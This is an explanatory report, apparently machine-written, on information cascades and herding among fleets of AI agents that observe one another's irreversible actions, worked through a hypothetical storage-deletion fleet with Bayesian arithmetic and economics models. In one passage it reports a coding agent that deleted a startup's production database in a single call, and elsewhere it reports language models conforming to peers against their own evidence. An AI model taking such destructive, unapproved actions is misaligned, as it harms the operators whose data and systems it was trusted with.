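# Herding among AI agents that watch each other take irreversible actions

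## The problem and the example used throughout

Herding is the tendency of decision-makers who can observe one another to settle on the same choice. Economists have studied it since the early 1990s with formal models, mostly of people. For instance, transplant patients turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue turned them down. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), includes this case among many others.

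Herding can also happen among AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them run code, call other software or send messages. A company may deploy a fleet of agents that work on similar tasks at the same time, each making its own decisions. If the agents can see what their peers have done, each has reason to treat those actions as evidence. This is usually sensible, but it can spread a mistake from the first two or three agents to the rest, and if the mistake is a deletion, payment or deployment, it may be irreversible. It can even lead the whole fleet to hold off from something it should have done.

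### The storage-volume fleet

Suppose a company runs a hundred maintenance agents. Each manages one storage volume, a block of disk space attached to a server, and all of them work under the same clean-up rule: delete any volume that no service has used for ninety days. The agents do not know whether the rule is sound. Either every volume it selects can be deleted safely, or the rule is mistaken, perhaps because the usage records omit a job that runs once a year, and every one of those volumes still holds data that somebody needs.

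The agents take turns in a fixed order, and each makes one decision. (Letting an agent wait for others to go first changes the result.) Each agent can inspect the file dates, labels and leftover configuration on its own volume. What it finds is its private signal, which is evidence about the right action that the other agents cannot see directly. It can also read a shared log of which peers have had their turn and whether they deleted. The log does not record what those peers found.

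The following numbers stay fixed for the rest of the report. Before any agent inspects the files, the rule is equally likely to be sound or mistaken. A private signal is correct with probability 0.7, called its signal precision, so an inspection favours deletion 70% of the time if the rule is sound and 30% of the time if it is mistaken. Given the state of the rule, errors in different inspections are independent. This assumption is standard in the theory but questionable for copies of a single model, which may misread similar files in the same way.

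An agent gains 1 for a correct deletion, loses 2 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for not deleting. Its payoff depends on the rule and its own choice, not on how many others delete, so agents get no reward simply for agreeing.

Write q for the probability that the rule is sound, given everything the agent knows. Deleting then has an expected payoff of

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 2 = 3q − 2,

which is positive only when q is above 2/3. So the agent should delete only if the probability that the rule is sound exceeds 2/3.

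*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out a general model in which people adopt a behaviour when its expected gain covers its cost. The storage example is a case of this model with a gain of 3 or 0 and a cost of 2, so an agent acts only when the probability of the gain is at least 2/3. In the paper's own example, the gain is 1 or 0 and the cost is 1/2, so the threshold is 1/2, and a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The storage agents refrain when their evidence is evenly balanced because their threshold is higher.

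### Bayes' rule in odds form

To find q, an agent has to combine several pieces of evidence, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds that the rule is sound are q/(1 − q), so a probability of 2/3 is the same as odds of 2 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the rule is sound ÷ probability of the evidence if it is mistaken).

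The starting odds are 1. A favourable signal multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7. The two cancel exactly, so only the difference between the counts matters:

odds = (7/3)^(favourable − unfavourable).

| Favourable minus unfavourable signals | Odds that the rule is sound | Probability | Expected payoff from deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3/7 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
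| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| +1 | 7/3 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| +2 | 49/9 | 0.84 | +0.53 |
| +3 | 343/27 | 0.93 | +0.78 |

An agent with no log to read therefore follows its own inspection. It deletes on a favourable signal, though 0.70 is barely above the threshold. Averaged over both states of the rule, this policy earns 0.05 per agent, a tenth of the 0.5 that an agent would earn if it knew the truth. Pooling a hundred inspections would bring the payoff very close to 0.5, since a large majority of them would almost certainly favour the correct answer. The agents in the example cannot pool their inspections, though, because they see only their peers' actions.

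### Public belief, cascades and herds

The public belief is the probability that an observer would assign to each possibility after seeing only the agents' past actions. It starts at 0.5. If the first agent deletes, the observer can work out that the agent's signal was favourable, and the public belief that the rule is sound rises to 0.7. If the first agent refrains, the belief falls to 0.3.

The second agent adds its own signal to that. If the first agent deleted and the second agent's own inspection is favourable, its belief is 0.84 and it deletes. If its inspection is unfavourable, its belief returns to 0.5 and it refrains. On average it earns 0.155, about three times what it would earn without the log. The first agent did not intend this benefit, which economists call an information externality. The term refers to the value that an agent's action or outcome has for those who observe it,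 which the agent does not count when it chooses. The externality disappears when an action stops revealing anything.

In an information cascade, an agent would choose the same action whatever its private signal. Later agents therefore learn nothing from its action, and the public belief does not change. In the storage example, a cascade can begin as early as the second agent and can lead agents to the wrong action.

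A herd is a run of agents who all choose the same action from some point on, for whatever reason. People often use "herd" and "cascade" interchangeably, and Bikhchandani and colleagues warn in their survey that "herding" has several meanings even among economists. An engineer could identify a herd from the log of actions, but the log alone cannot establish a cascade, because that depends on what the agents would have done with different private evidence. Herds can form without cascades, and where payoffs depend on what others do, an agent can be in a cascade without joining a herd.

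### What makes an action irreversible

An irreversible action, such as deleting data without a backup, is one that nobody can undo without using an unacceptable amount of resources. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, defines it in nearly the same way, as an action for which no compensation exists or compensation would take a prohibitive amount of resources.

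Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever acted must already be able to write it back without another person stepping in, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of recoverability and put 115 in the least recoverable class. Which actions count as final is still partly a matter of judgement. The labels are drafts, and a reviewer working mostly from AI suggestions matched only 75 of the 148 that the reviewer rated, placing another 67 higher.

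Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the system around it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses, with a single call to its hosting company, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company's programming interface carried out deletions at once, with no undo, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse them. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The deletion still failed the second of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions at the time, because the customer could not reverse it without Railway's help. In the storage example, no such recovery is possible.

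Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by agents were irreversible, typically emails to customers. That is still about 8,000 actions in a sample from one provider. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified them and tended to overestimate human involvement. The researchers looked at each call in isolation, so the figures don't show how many of those agents could see what others had done.

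### Four causes of identical behaviour

Suppose all hundred maintenance agents delete their volumes. An engineer who reads the log afterwards still has to work out why.

The agents may have learned from one another, each taking the earlier deletions as evidence that the rule is sound. This is informational herding, the only one of the possible causes that cascade theory is meant to explain.

They may instead have reacted to the same input. If every agent consults the same faulty usage record, all of them can delete even with the log switched off. In *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001) call this clustering and do not count it as herding, which they say requires interaction. Agents running the same model are especially prone to clustering. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also reports that models from the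 same family tended to share leanings more strongly than models from different providers.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), large populations of agents, each population running a single model, recommended songs from a list of 48. When the agents could not see one another's choices, two random halves of a population produced almost the same distribution of recommendations. When they could see running totals, eight parallel populations of the same model drifted apart, each toward its own favourites. Agreement that comes from a shared input tends to repeat when someone reruns the fleet, while agreement that comes from following peers depends on who went first and what they happened to pick. The songs had no right answer, so we can't tell from this result whether the followers were learning or merely conforming.

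Conformity is a separate cause of herding. An agent may match the others because agreement is rewarded, because dissent is penalized, or because its training left it inclined to follow the majority. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate this with a vote on whether a banana or an apple would look better in a room. They gave each model a preference and told it that its peers preferred the other fruit. Four of six models switched more often when the ballot carried their name than when it was anonymous, although the name gave them no information about which fruit would look better. Five of the six switched more often when told that the vote would affect a later evaluation. Five also switched more often when the peers had supposedly seen the room, which is a reason to learn from them, so the same model can evidently both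 conform to its peers and learn from them.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses a neater test to tell the two apart, looking at cases where public and private evidence cancel out. In a legal scenario with high uncertainty, the models sided with their own evidence significantly less than half the time, which hints that they conformed more than the evidence warranted. The same test applies to the storage fleet. An agent that has seen one deletion and then finds its own volume in use is at a probability of 0.5, well below the 2/3 threshold for deleting. If it deletes anyway, it is either matching its peer or assuming that the peer has better evidence than its own.

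The remaining cause is instruction, when a coordinating agent or a peer tells the others to delete. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that people who can communicate credibly and freely should reach the correct choice, but that applies to messages that carry evidence. An agent that reports "My volume was empty" gives the others evidence, while one that says only "Delete yours" doesn't share whatever evidence it had.

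These causes can act together, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, hiding the log would stop the agents from learning from each other's deletions, but it would not stop a hundred copies of one model from all misreading the same file.

### Where agents see what others have done

Software repositories are the most obvious place to look for this herding. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five coding agents across 61,000 repositories. It also introduces a system in which agents coordinate by reading and writing shared task records. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on 577,045 pairs of agent contributions that were active at the same time, though this overlap does not prove that one agent looked at another's work. *Decentralized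 Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) addresses that question more directly by varying how much of the repository, and of the other agent's work, each agent can see.

Logs and edit histories serve the same purpose, sometimes by accident. In June 2026, thousands of agents began leaving notes for one another on a small public wiki, where each could read the current page and a list of recent edits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the full record.

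Financial systems also expose actions. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes how agents can use public blockchain ledgers to trace the activity of individual wallets. It is less clear how many agents do this with real money at stake. Of the ten investment-agent projects in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), only three actively traded pooled funds. Market prices provide less detail than ledgers because they reflect many trades at once, without showing who traded or on what evidence.

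The elements of the storage example all occur elsewhere, though seldom together. Two questions remain. Does a theory about agents who apply Bayes' rule to independent evidence describe fleets of language-model agents? And what changes if the agents share a training origin, meaning that they run the same model, or models built from the same data, base model or training steps, so that their private signals may all be wrong together?

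## How a wrong cascade forms when agents act in turn

Two papers published in 1992 explained how sensible people can follow one another into a mistake. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, uses the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people choose between them one at a time, and everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first.

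The first person has a tip for A and goes there. The second person has a tip for B but infers from the first person's choice that their tip was for A. The two tips cancel out, leaving A's slight initial advantage, so the second person also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from the second, who would have gone to A with either tip, and therefore faces the same decision the second did. The same is true of everyone after them, so all hundred people end up at A.

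In Banerjee's formal model, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which pays. Some have a tip about which one it is. If half of them have a tip and half of the tips are right, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody finds the right option, however many people take part. If they couldn't see one another's choices, about a quarter of a large population would find it.

Bikhchandani and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion with the model that the storage example follows. If private signals can take only a finite number of values, a cascade is practically certain to begin as the line of agents grows. This is because, if actions kept revealing evidence, the record would eventually outweigh any single private signal, and the next agent would ignore its own.

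### The storage fleet, agent by agent

An agent in the storage fleet needs only the public belief and its own inspection to choose. The public belief can take four values. The figures in brackets are the agent's own belief, after its inspection, that the rule is sound. The agent deletes only if this belief exceeds 2/3.

| What the log shows | Public belief | Favourable inspection | Unfavourable inspection |
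|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only pairs of a deletion and then a refusal | 0.50 | deletes (0.70) | refrains (0.30) |
| The same, then one deletion | 0.70 | deletes (0.84) | refrains (0.50) |
| The same, then two deletions | 0.84 | deletes (0.93) | deletes (0.70) |
| The same, then one refusal | 0.30 | refrains (0.50) | refrains (0.16) |

In the first two rows, the agent's action reveals what it found. In the last two, the agent is in a cascade because it acts the same way whatever it finds. If the first agent refrains from deleting, the whole fleet does too, because even a favourable inspection only brings the second agent back to 0.50. A cascade of deleting takes two deletions in a row. If the first agent deletes and the second refrains, their signals cancel and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

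### How often the fleet settles on the wrong action

Suppose the rule is sound, and let x be the probability that the fleet wrongly settles on refraining. The first agent refrains with probability 0.30. With probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the first agent deletes, the second refrains, and the process starts again. So

x = 0.30 + 0.21x, which gives x = 0.30/0.79, or about 38%.

The fleet correctly settles on deleting with probability 0.49/0.79, or 62%. If the rule is mistaken, an inspection is favourable only 30% of the time. Two deletions in a row then have probability 0.09, and the fleet wrongly settles on deleting with probability 0.09/0.79, or about 11%.

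The following table compares an agent late in the line with agents that have other sources of information. The agent with 11 pooled inspections can read ten earlier inspection reports as well as its own, and deletes if at least six of the 11 are favourable.

| What the agent can use | Wrongly refrains if the rule is sound | Wrongly deletes if it is mistaken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own inspection only | 30% | 30% | 0.05 |
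| Its own inspection and the log of actions | 38% | 11% | 0.20 |
| 11 pooled inspections | 8% | 8% | 0.38 |
| The truth | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

Reading the log roughly quadruples the payoff. But it makes wrong refusals more common than if every agent worked alone, and it falls far short of what 11 inspections could achieve. On average, fewer than two of the hundred inspections influence the log before a cascade begins. The probability that ten agents act without starting a cascade is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

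The two error rates differ because the stakes are unequal. If a wrong deletion carried a loss of 1 instead of 2, the threshold would be 1/2, and an agent with evenly balanced evidence would be indifferent. Bikhchandani and colleagues have such agents toss a coin, and the fleet then goes wrong about 25% of the time in either state. Before rounding, that is exactly the average of the two error rates in the original example, so the larger loss turns some wrong deletions into wrong refusals without reducing the total. If indifferent agents followed their own inspection instead, the error rate would fall to about 16%, because the second agent's action would always reveal what its inspection found.

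Higher stakes can also prevent agents from learning from each other at all. If the penalty for a wrong deletion were 3, the threshold would be 3/4, and one favourable inspection would not make an agent confident enough to delete. No agent would ever delete, even if all hundred inspections were favourable.

### Why a thousand followers add no evidence

In a cascade of deleting, an agent is certain to delete whether the rule is sound or mistaken, so each new deletion leaves the odds that the rule is sound unchanged. The public belief stays at 0.84 from the second deletion to the thousandth. An observer who counted a thousand deletions as a thousand separate inspections would be almost certain that the rule was sound, although there is a 16% chance that it is mistaken.

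The outcome also depends heavily on the order of the evidence. If the first two inspections are favourable and the next two are unfavourable, everyone deletes. If the same four results arrive in reverse order, everyone refrains.

A long cascade is also easy to break because it contains so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public signal weaker than one agent's private signal can break one. In a cascade of deleting, an agent with an unfavourable inspection has a belief of 0.70, just above the threshold of 2/3. If the company publishes a spot check that points against the rule and is right just 54% of the time, the agent's belief falls just below the threshold. It then refrains, and agents' actions depend on their inspections again. A cascade of refraining is harder to break. An agent with a favourable inspection has a belief of 0.50, so a published check in favour of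 the rule would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time, though it could still be less reliable than a single inspection.

Even the possibility that circumstances have changed can break a cascade. If there is a 10% chance that somebody has since rewritten the rule, and the new version is equally likely to be sound or mistaken, an agent in the deleting cascade goes back to using its own inspection, but an agent in the refraining cascade still does not.

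Breaking a cascade gives the fleet another chance to choose the right action, but it can settle on the wrong one again. Repeated disclosures are more reliable. In the 1992 paper's example with equal stakes and a signal precision of 0.75, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if nothing is published. One public signal per thousand people, on average, raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. According to the paper, fragility partly offsets the harm cascades do, because people can quickly reverse a wrong decision. The storage agents can't reverse theirs, so a late disclosure helps only agents that haven't acted yet.

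An early disclosure can even make later agents less accurate, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey. Suppose the stakes are equal and the company publishes a notice that is right 71% of the time before the first agent acts. The notice outweighs any single inspection, so every agent follows it and is right 71% of the time. Without the notice, later agents would have been right about 75% of the time. Letting a slightly more accurate agent go first has a similar effect. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which limited senior judges' influence on the rest.

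### Bounded and unbounded signals

Every inspection in the storage example gives equally strong evidence, but real evidence varies in strength. An agent might find an ambiguous label on one volume and a payroll file that someone opened yesterday on another. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, worked out how much the cascade result depends on the strength of the evidence.

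Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how far any one of them can move an agent's belief. They are unbounded if arbitrarily strong evidence is possible in either direction, however rarely it turns up. The argument is easiest in logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Let R be the logarithm of the public odds that the rule is sound, and r the logarithm of the factor by which an agent's own evidence multiplies them. A storage agent deletes if

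R + r > log 2 ≈ 0.69.

An inspection gives r = +0.85 or −0.85, so it can change the agent's choice only while R is between about −0.15 and 1.54. R starts at 0. One refusal takes it to −0.85, and two deletions take it to 1.69. Either way, R is then outside the range and stays outside it. Any bounded signal has a range like this, so the public belief can never approach certainty, and there is always some chance that the fleet settles permanently on the wrong action.

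With unbounded signals there is no such range, because a strong enough signal can overturn any public belief short of certainty. Suppose the public belief settled at 0.9. Each agent would still have some chance of going against the log, and that chance would be higher if the log favored the wrong action. Observers would therefore keep getting weak evidence from the agents' actions, which would move the belief away from 0.9, so the belief can settle only at certainty.

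The public belief can't settle at certainty of the wrong answer, either. That would require the odds of the false state against the true one to grow without limit. Given the true state, the average of these odds over all possible histories never changes, so they grow without limit with probability zero. The public belief must therefore approach the truth.

The agents' actions converge along with the public belief. An agent that breaks with a long herd has seen the whole log and still decided against the herd, so a successor with no evidence of its own should copy the dissenter. *Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen's 2018 entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, calls this the overturning principle. Each dissent therefore swings the public belief, which could not converge if dissent never stopped. Since the belief does converge, dissent must stop, and eventually every agent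 takes the correct action.

The entry acknowledges that, in practice, people may not let one dissenter overturn a herd of a million. For instance, if some agents choose at random, a dissenter might be one of them. In that version of the model, the public belief still converges, but the argument that everyone ends up acting alike no longer works without changes.

### Herds without cascades

Signals can also be bounded but vary smoothly in strength. In one of the entry's examples, an agent's private evidence leaves it with a belief anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, with all values equally likely. If the stakes are equal, the public belief approaches one of those two limits, where a cascade would begin, but never reaches it. This is called a limit cascade. Strong enough opposing evidence would always change an agent's choice, but agents with such evidence become rare so quickly that from some point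 on none appears. In this example the herd is wrong one time in three.

Smith and Sørensen conclude that cascades are the exception. They arise mainly because modellers tend to choose signals with a few discrete values, whereas herds arise under almost any assumptions. The storage fleet would lose the same volumes in a herd as in a cascade.

Unbounded signals rule out permanent error, but learning can be extremely slow. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, calculated how the logarithm of the public odds grows with the number of agents, t. It grows in proportion to t if agents can see one another's signals, but only to √(log t) if they see just actions and the signals follow a normal distribution. At the slower rate, doubling the log odds reached after 100 agents takes 100 million agents.

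Learning slows because observers learn less from each conforming action as the public belief grows stronger. Each such action raises the log odds that the herd is right by roughly the probability that an agent would have dissented if the herd were wrong. That probability shrinks because dissenting takes ever stronger private evidence. With normally distributed signals, the mistakes eventually stop, but the expected time until the last one is infinite. That time is finite if very strong signals are more common.

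Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that no data could show whether decisive signals are extremely rare or never occur, so they treat the choice between the two models as a matter of convenience. A guarantee that learning eventually succeeds is of little use to a fleet of a hundred agents making irreversible decisions.

### Why finer choices help

The storage log records only whether each agent deleted, so later agents can't tell how strong its evidence was. Banerjee points out that investors who can vary the size of their investment reveal much more. A storage agent could similarly choose how many days to keep a volume before deleting it, with a more doubtful agent choosing a longer delay. If the choice varies smoothly with belief, later agents can work out each signal exactly, and no cascade forms.

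Adding just a few options does not reliably reduce errors. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues considers agents who choose a number between 0 and 1, where the right answer is either 0 or 1 and the penalty is the square of the distance from it. Each agent's private signal is correct with probability 0.7. With only 0 and 1 available, the root-mean-square error in the eventual cascade is about 0.39. Adding 1/2 raises it to 0.5, because the first agent now prefers the middle option whatever its signal, so its choice reveals nothing and everyone copies it. With five evenly spaced options, the error falls below 0.2. If signals are correct with probability only 0.51, even 49 options are no better than three.

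Whether herds form also depends on payoffs. Banerjee's model has a continuous range of options but still produces herds, because a near miss earns nothing and agents therefore have no reason to adjust their choices slightly. Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that continuous choices don't eliminate herds in investment if investors can also choose when to act.

### Agents that can pay for more checks

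An AI agent with tools can usually do more than read a label. It could search for scheduled jobs that use the volume, open a copy of the data or message the team that created it. If the checks' errors are independent, an agent that keeps checking can build up evidence without limit, as in the unbounded case, but every check takes time and computing power.

Suppose the first inspection is free and the agent can buy a second, equally reliable one. The log shows two deletions, each based on one inspection, and the agent's own first inspection is unfavourable. Its belief is 0.70, and deleting straight away is worth 0.10. If it buys the second inspection and deletes only on a favourable result, it can expect 0.49 × 1 − 0.09 × 2 = 0.31, so the inspection is worth 0.21. An agent that sees one refusal and has a favourable first inspection has a belief of 0.50, and a second inspection is worth only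 0.05 to it. If the price is between 0.05 and 0.21, agents in a cascade of deleting would buy the second inspection and break the cascade, but agents in a cascade of refraining would not buy it and the cascade would continue.

If q is the probability an agent assigns to the rule being sound, even a conclusive check is worth at most 2(1 − q) to an agent that would otherwise delete and q to one that would otherwise refrain. If checking reduces the agent's payoff by 0.04, the agent won't check once q is above 0.98 or below 0.04. A smaller reduction makes permanent error less likely, but the storage fleet could rule it out only if the reduction were zero. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude more generally in their survey that if gathering any private evidence reduces payoffs even a little, agents eventually stop gathering it, and learning stops even when signals are unbounded. An agent with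 tools is therefore closer to the case of bounded signals.

Because of the information externality, each agent also undervalues checks. After two deletions, a conclusive check is worth at most 0.31 to an agent that relies on the log alone, but if the agent published the result, it would be worth about 30 in total to the 98 agents that have yet to act. Smith and Sørensen report in their dictionary entry that if agents choose more informative actions to help their successors, and the successors understand this, cascades become harder to enter and later agents generally do better. A company that runs the whole fleet could instruct its agents to choose such actions, whereas strangers choosing a restaurant have little reason to help later customers.

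## How waiting for others changes the result

So far, each storage agent has had one turn in a fixed order. Most real agents can choose when to act. A maintenance agent can usually delete a volume tomorrow instead of today, and by then its peers may have shown what they think of the rule. Economists use the term "strategic delay" for waiting to learn from what others do first.

Free timing also changes what agents can learn from the log. In the fixed-order version, a refusal used up a turn and left an entry. If agents can wait, an agent that has decided against deleting looks the same as one that is still deciding, because neither has deleted anything. Other agents have to work out what the lack of an entry means.

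### Two agents and two days

Suppose two storage agents can each delete their own volume today, tomorrow or never. Both have already inspected their volumes, and tomorrow each will see whether the other deleted today. Tomorrow's payoffs are multiplied by 0.9, so a correct deletion then brings 0.9 and a wrong one loses 1.8.

An agent with an unfavourable inspection never deletes. It gives the rule a 0.30 probability of being sound, and seeing the other agent delete would raise that only to 0.50, still below the threshold of 2/3. An agent with a favourable inspection puts the probability at 0.70 and has to choose between deleting today, which has an expected value of 0.10, and waiting.

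It can't be right for every agent with a favourable inspection to delete at once. If the other agent did so, its behaviour today would reveal exactly what it had found. An agent that waited, and then deleted only if the other had, would be acting on two favourable inspections. Given its own favourable inspection, the chance that the rule is sound and the other inspection is also favourable is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance that the rule is mistaken and the other inspection is favourable anyway is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Waiting would therefore be worth

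0.9 × (0.49 × 1 − 0.09 × 2) = 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.279,

nearly three times the 0.10 from deleting today.

It can't be right for both agents to wait, either. If one agent is certain to wait, the other gets no new evidence by waiting until tomorrow. Deleting then is worth only 0.09, so the second agent would do better to delete today.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If the two agents are alike and follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to leave the matter partly to chance. Let p be the probability that an agent with a favourable inspection deletes today. The other agent, if it waits, then sees a deletion less often, and the part of its payoff that comes from following one shrinks to 0.31p. If it sees no deletion, it can still go ahead, which adds 0.10 − 0.31p, or it can refrain and add nothing. So

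value of waiting = 0.9 × max(0.10, 0.31p).

The value of waiting equals 0.10, the value of deleting today, when p = 0.10/(0.9 × 0.31), or about 0.36. Both agents would prefer to wait if p were higher and to act if it were lower.

### What the delay costs

At p = 0.36, waiting is worth 0.111 before the delay multiplier and 0.100 after it. The information gained from the other agent is worth 0.011, and the delay cancels this gain. On average, the agents do no better than if neither could see the other.

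They do behave differently, though. The table averages over the two agents and, in the last column, over both states of the rule.

| Arrangement | Chance an agent deletes if the rule is sound | Chance it deletes if the rule is mistaken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can see the other | 70% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Both are free to wait | 36% | 13% | 0.05 |
| One acts today and the other waits | 60% | 20% | 0.09 |

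Free timing more than halves wrong deletions, but it also roughly halves correct ones. The agents would do better if one of them always acted on its own inspection today while the other waited. That arrangement is also an equilibrium, but the agent that goes first still gets only 0.10 when its inspection is favourable, while the other gets 0.279. Both would rather go second, and nothing in the example determines which one does.

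Waiting can prevent both agents from deleting even when the rule is sound and both inspections are favourable. If the rule is sound, both inspections are favourable with probability 0.49, and each agent then waits with probability 0.64, so the chance that both have good evidence and both wait is 0.49 × 0.64², or about 20%. The next day, each sees that the other has not deleted. The other agent might have had an unfavourable inspection or might simply have been waiting, and allowing for both possibilities lowers each agent's belief that the rule is sound from 0.70 to 0.662. That is just below the 2/3 needed to delete, so neither agent ever does.

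A smaller penalty for delay would not help. If tomorrow's payoffs were worth almost as much as today's, p would fall to 0.32 and this outcome would become slightly more common, at 22%. Agents with a favourable inspection would all delete immediately, instead of sometimes waiting, only if tomorrow's payoffs were multiplied by less than about 0.32.

Economists studied a similar standoff before the cascade models appeared. In Hendricks and Kovenock's 1989 model, two firms with private information decide how soon to drill for oil, and each wants to see the other's result first. Santugini (2012), in *Step-by-Step Explanation of Hendricks and Kovenock (1989)'s Model of Social Learning*, shows that this game, too, has exactly one equilibrium in which both firms follow the same strategy.

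### Why a larger fleet does not solve the problem

A larger fleet gives each agent more peers to learn from, which makes waiting more attractive. This works against the benefit of having more agents who could go first. In a fleet of a hundred, about 70 will have favourable inspections if the rule is sound, but each has more reason to wait for the others.

With a hundred agents and the same two days, an agent with a favourable inspection has only about a 0.4% chance of deleting today. If the rule is sound, the chance that nobody deletes today is 73%, compared with 56% for two agents. After such a day, even agents with favourable inspections have a belief of about 0.66, so the fleet never deletes anything. In the fixed-order version, the fleet wrongly settled on refraining 38% of the time.

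Chamley and Gale established this pattern in general in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994). In their model, an unknown number of players receive an opportunity to invest, and players can't see who else has one. Opportunities are more common when conditions are good, so receiving one is an encouraging signal, and the only one a player gets. Each player can invest at any time or keep waiting, and everyone sees every investment. Nobody's payoff depends on what the others do.

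They proved that there is a single equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. In this equilibrium, after any history of investment, nobody invests again if investing has a negative expected payoff. If investing is worth more than waiting one period to learn everything that everyone knows, all players with an opportunity invest at once. Between these two cases, they invest with the probability that makes investing and waiting equally attractive, as in the storage example.

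A player can simplify the calculation by working out the value of waiting as if its decision in the next period were final. If investing still looks profitable in that period, other players must be willing to invest too, so the player loses nothing by investing with them. If it looks unprofitable, nobody will invest again and there is nothing more to learn. For the storage fleet, adding more days would therefore leave the chance of a silent first day at 73%. But agents would wait again after the first deletion instead of following it immediately, which would reduce the number of wrong deletions.

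Chamley and Gale found that as the number of players grows, the number who invest in a given period stops depending on the total, and additional players wait. Investment stays negligible for a while, then either collapses or surges once enough players have acted to reveal the true conditions. If players are also very patient, the chance that they invest when they shouldn't approaches zero, but a good opportunity can still go unused. Letting players choose when to act therefore pushes a large group towards too little action.

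Chamley and Gale showed that when players can respond to one another almost instantly, the game ends very quickly and investment can collapse in a kind of cascade. With longer periods between decisions, this herding can't happen. When periods are very short, players lose almost nothing by waiting, so only a few need to act to make waiting worthwhile, and those few reveal little. A single period in which nobody acts can then be enough to deter everyone. When periods are long, players lose more by waiting, so more of them act on their own evidence and their actions reveal more. Software agents that check a log every second are close to the short-period case.

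These results depend on the players being alike, following the same strategy and having no information except who has invested. The bias towards inaction also depends on how private information arrives. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that a 2004 model by Chamley, in which every agent can invest and receives a direct signal about conditions, has no such bias but has several equilibria. If agents expect only the most confident to act early, each early action is strong evidence, so waiting is valuable and only the most confident do act early. If they expect moderately confident agents to act early too, each early action is weaker evidence, so waiting is less valuable and those agents have good reason to act. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so identical groups with identical evidence can behave differently.

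### Taking turns without a timetable

The storage agents did better when one acted and the other waited. *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (Wang, 2011) extended this idea to larger groups. In its model, which is close to the storage example, each player has one good or bad signal. A good signal alone is enough to justify investing, and without any signal a player should not invest.

In each period, only a small group of players, which Wang calls a bunch, acts on its signals. The rest wait whatever their signals are. The bunch must be small enough that its members don't prefer to wait and learn from each other, but large enough that the players outside it learn enough to justify waiting. In the storage fleet, with tomorrow's payoffs multiplied by 0.9, the first bunch is a single agent. It decides from its own inspection while the other 99 watch, and if it refrains, they all refrain too.

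Every equilibrium of this kind gives the players a higher total payoff than the one in which they all randomize, because players outside the bunch benefit from the information it reveals. When players are patient enough, the least efficient of these equilibria resembles the fixed-order model, with one player deciding at a time until a herd forms. So the one-at-a-time order in earlier models can arise without anyone imposing it. In the most efficient equilibrium, players keep investing one by one according to their own signals, and they no longer herd on investing, though they can still herd on not investing.

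A bunch also changes how players should interpret the number who invest. In Wang's example of a thousand players, the first bunch has five. If all five invest, that is excellent news, even though the other 995 have done nothing. A player needs to know how many players are in the bunch, but not which ones.

These equilibria require some way to settle who belongs to which bunch. Wang found that if players differ slightly, for instance in how patient they are, one equilibrium gives the highest total payoff, and he suggests that they could coordinate on it. Copies of one model may not have such differences.

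### Sudden rushes behind the best-informed agent

Differences in the quality of evidence can also determine which agent acts first, because an agent with strong evidence has less to learn from its peers and loses more by waiting. In the storage example, a day's delay lowers the expected payoff by 0.01 for an agent with a belief of 0.70, but by 0.078 for an agent with a belief of 0.93.

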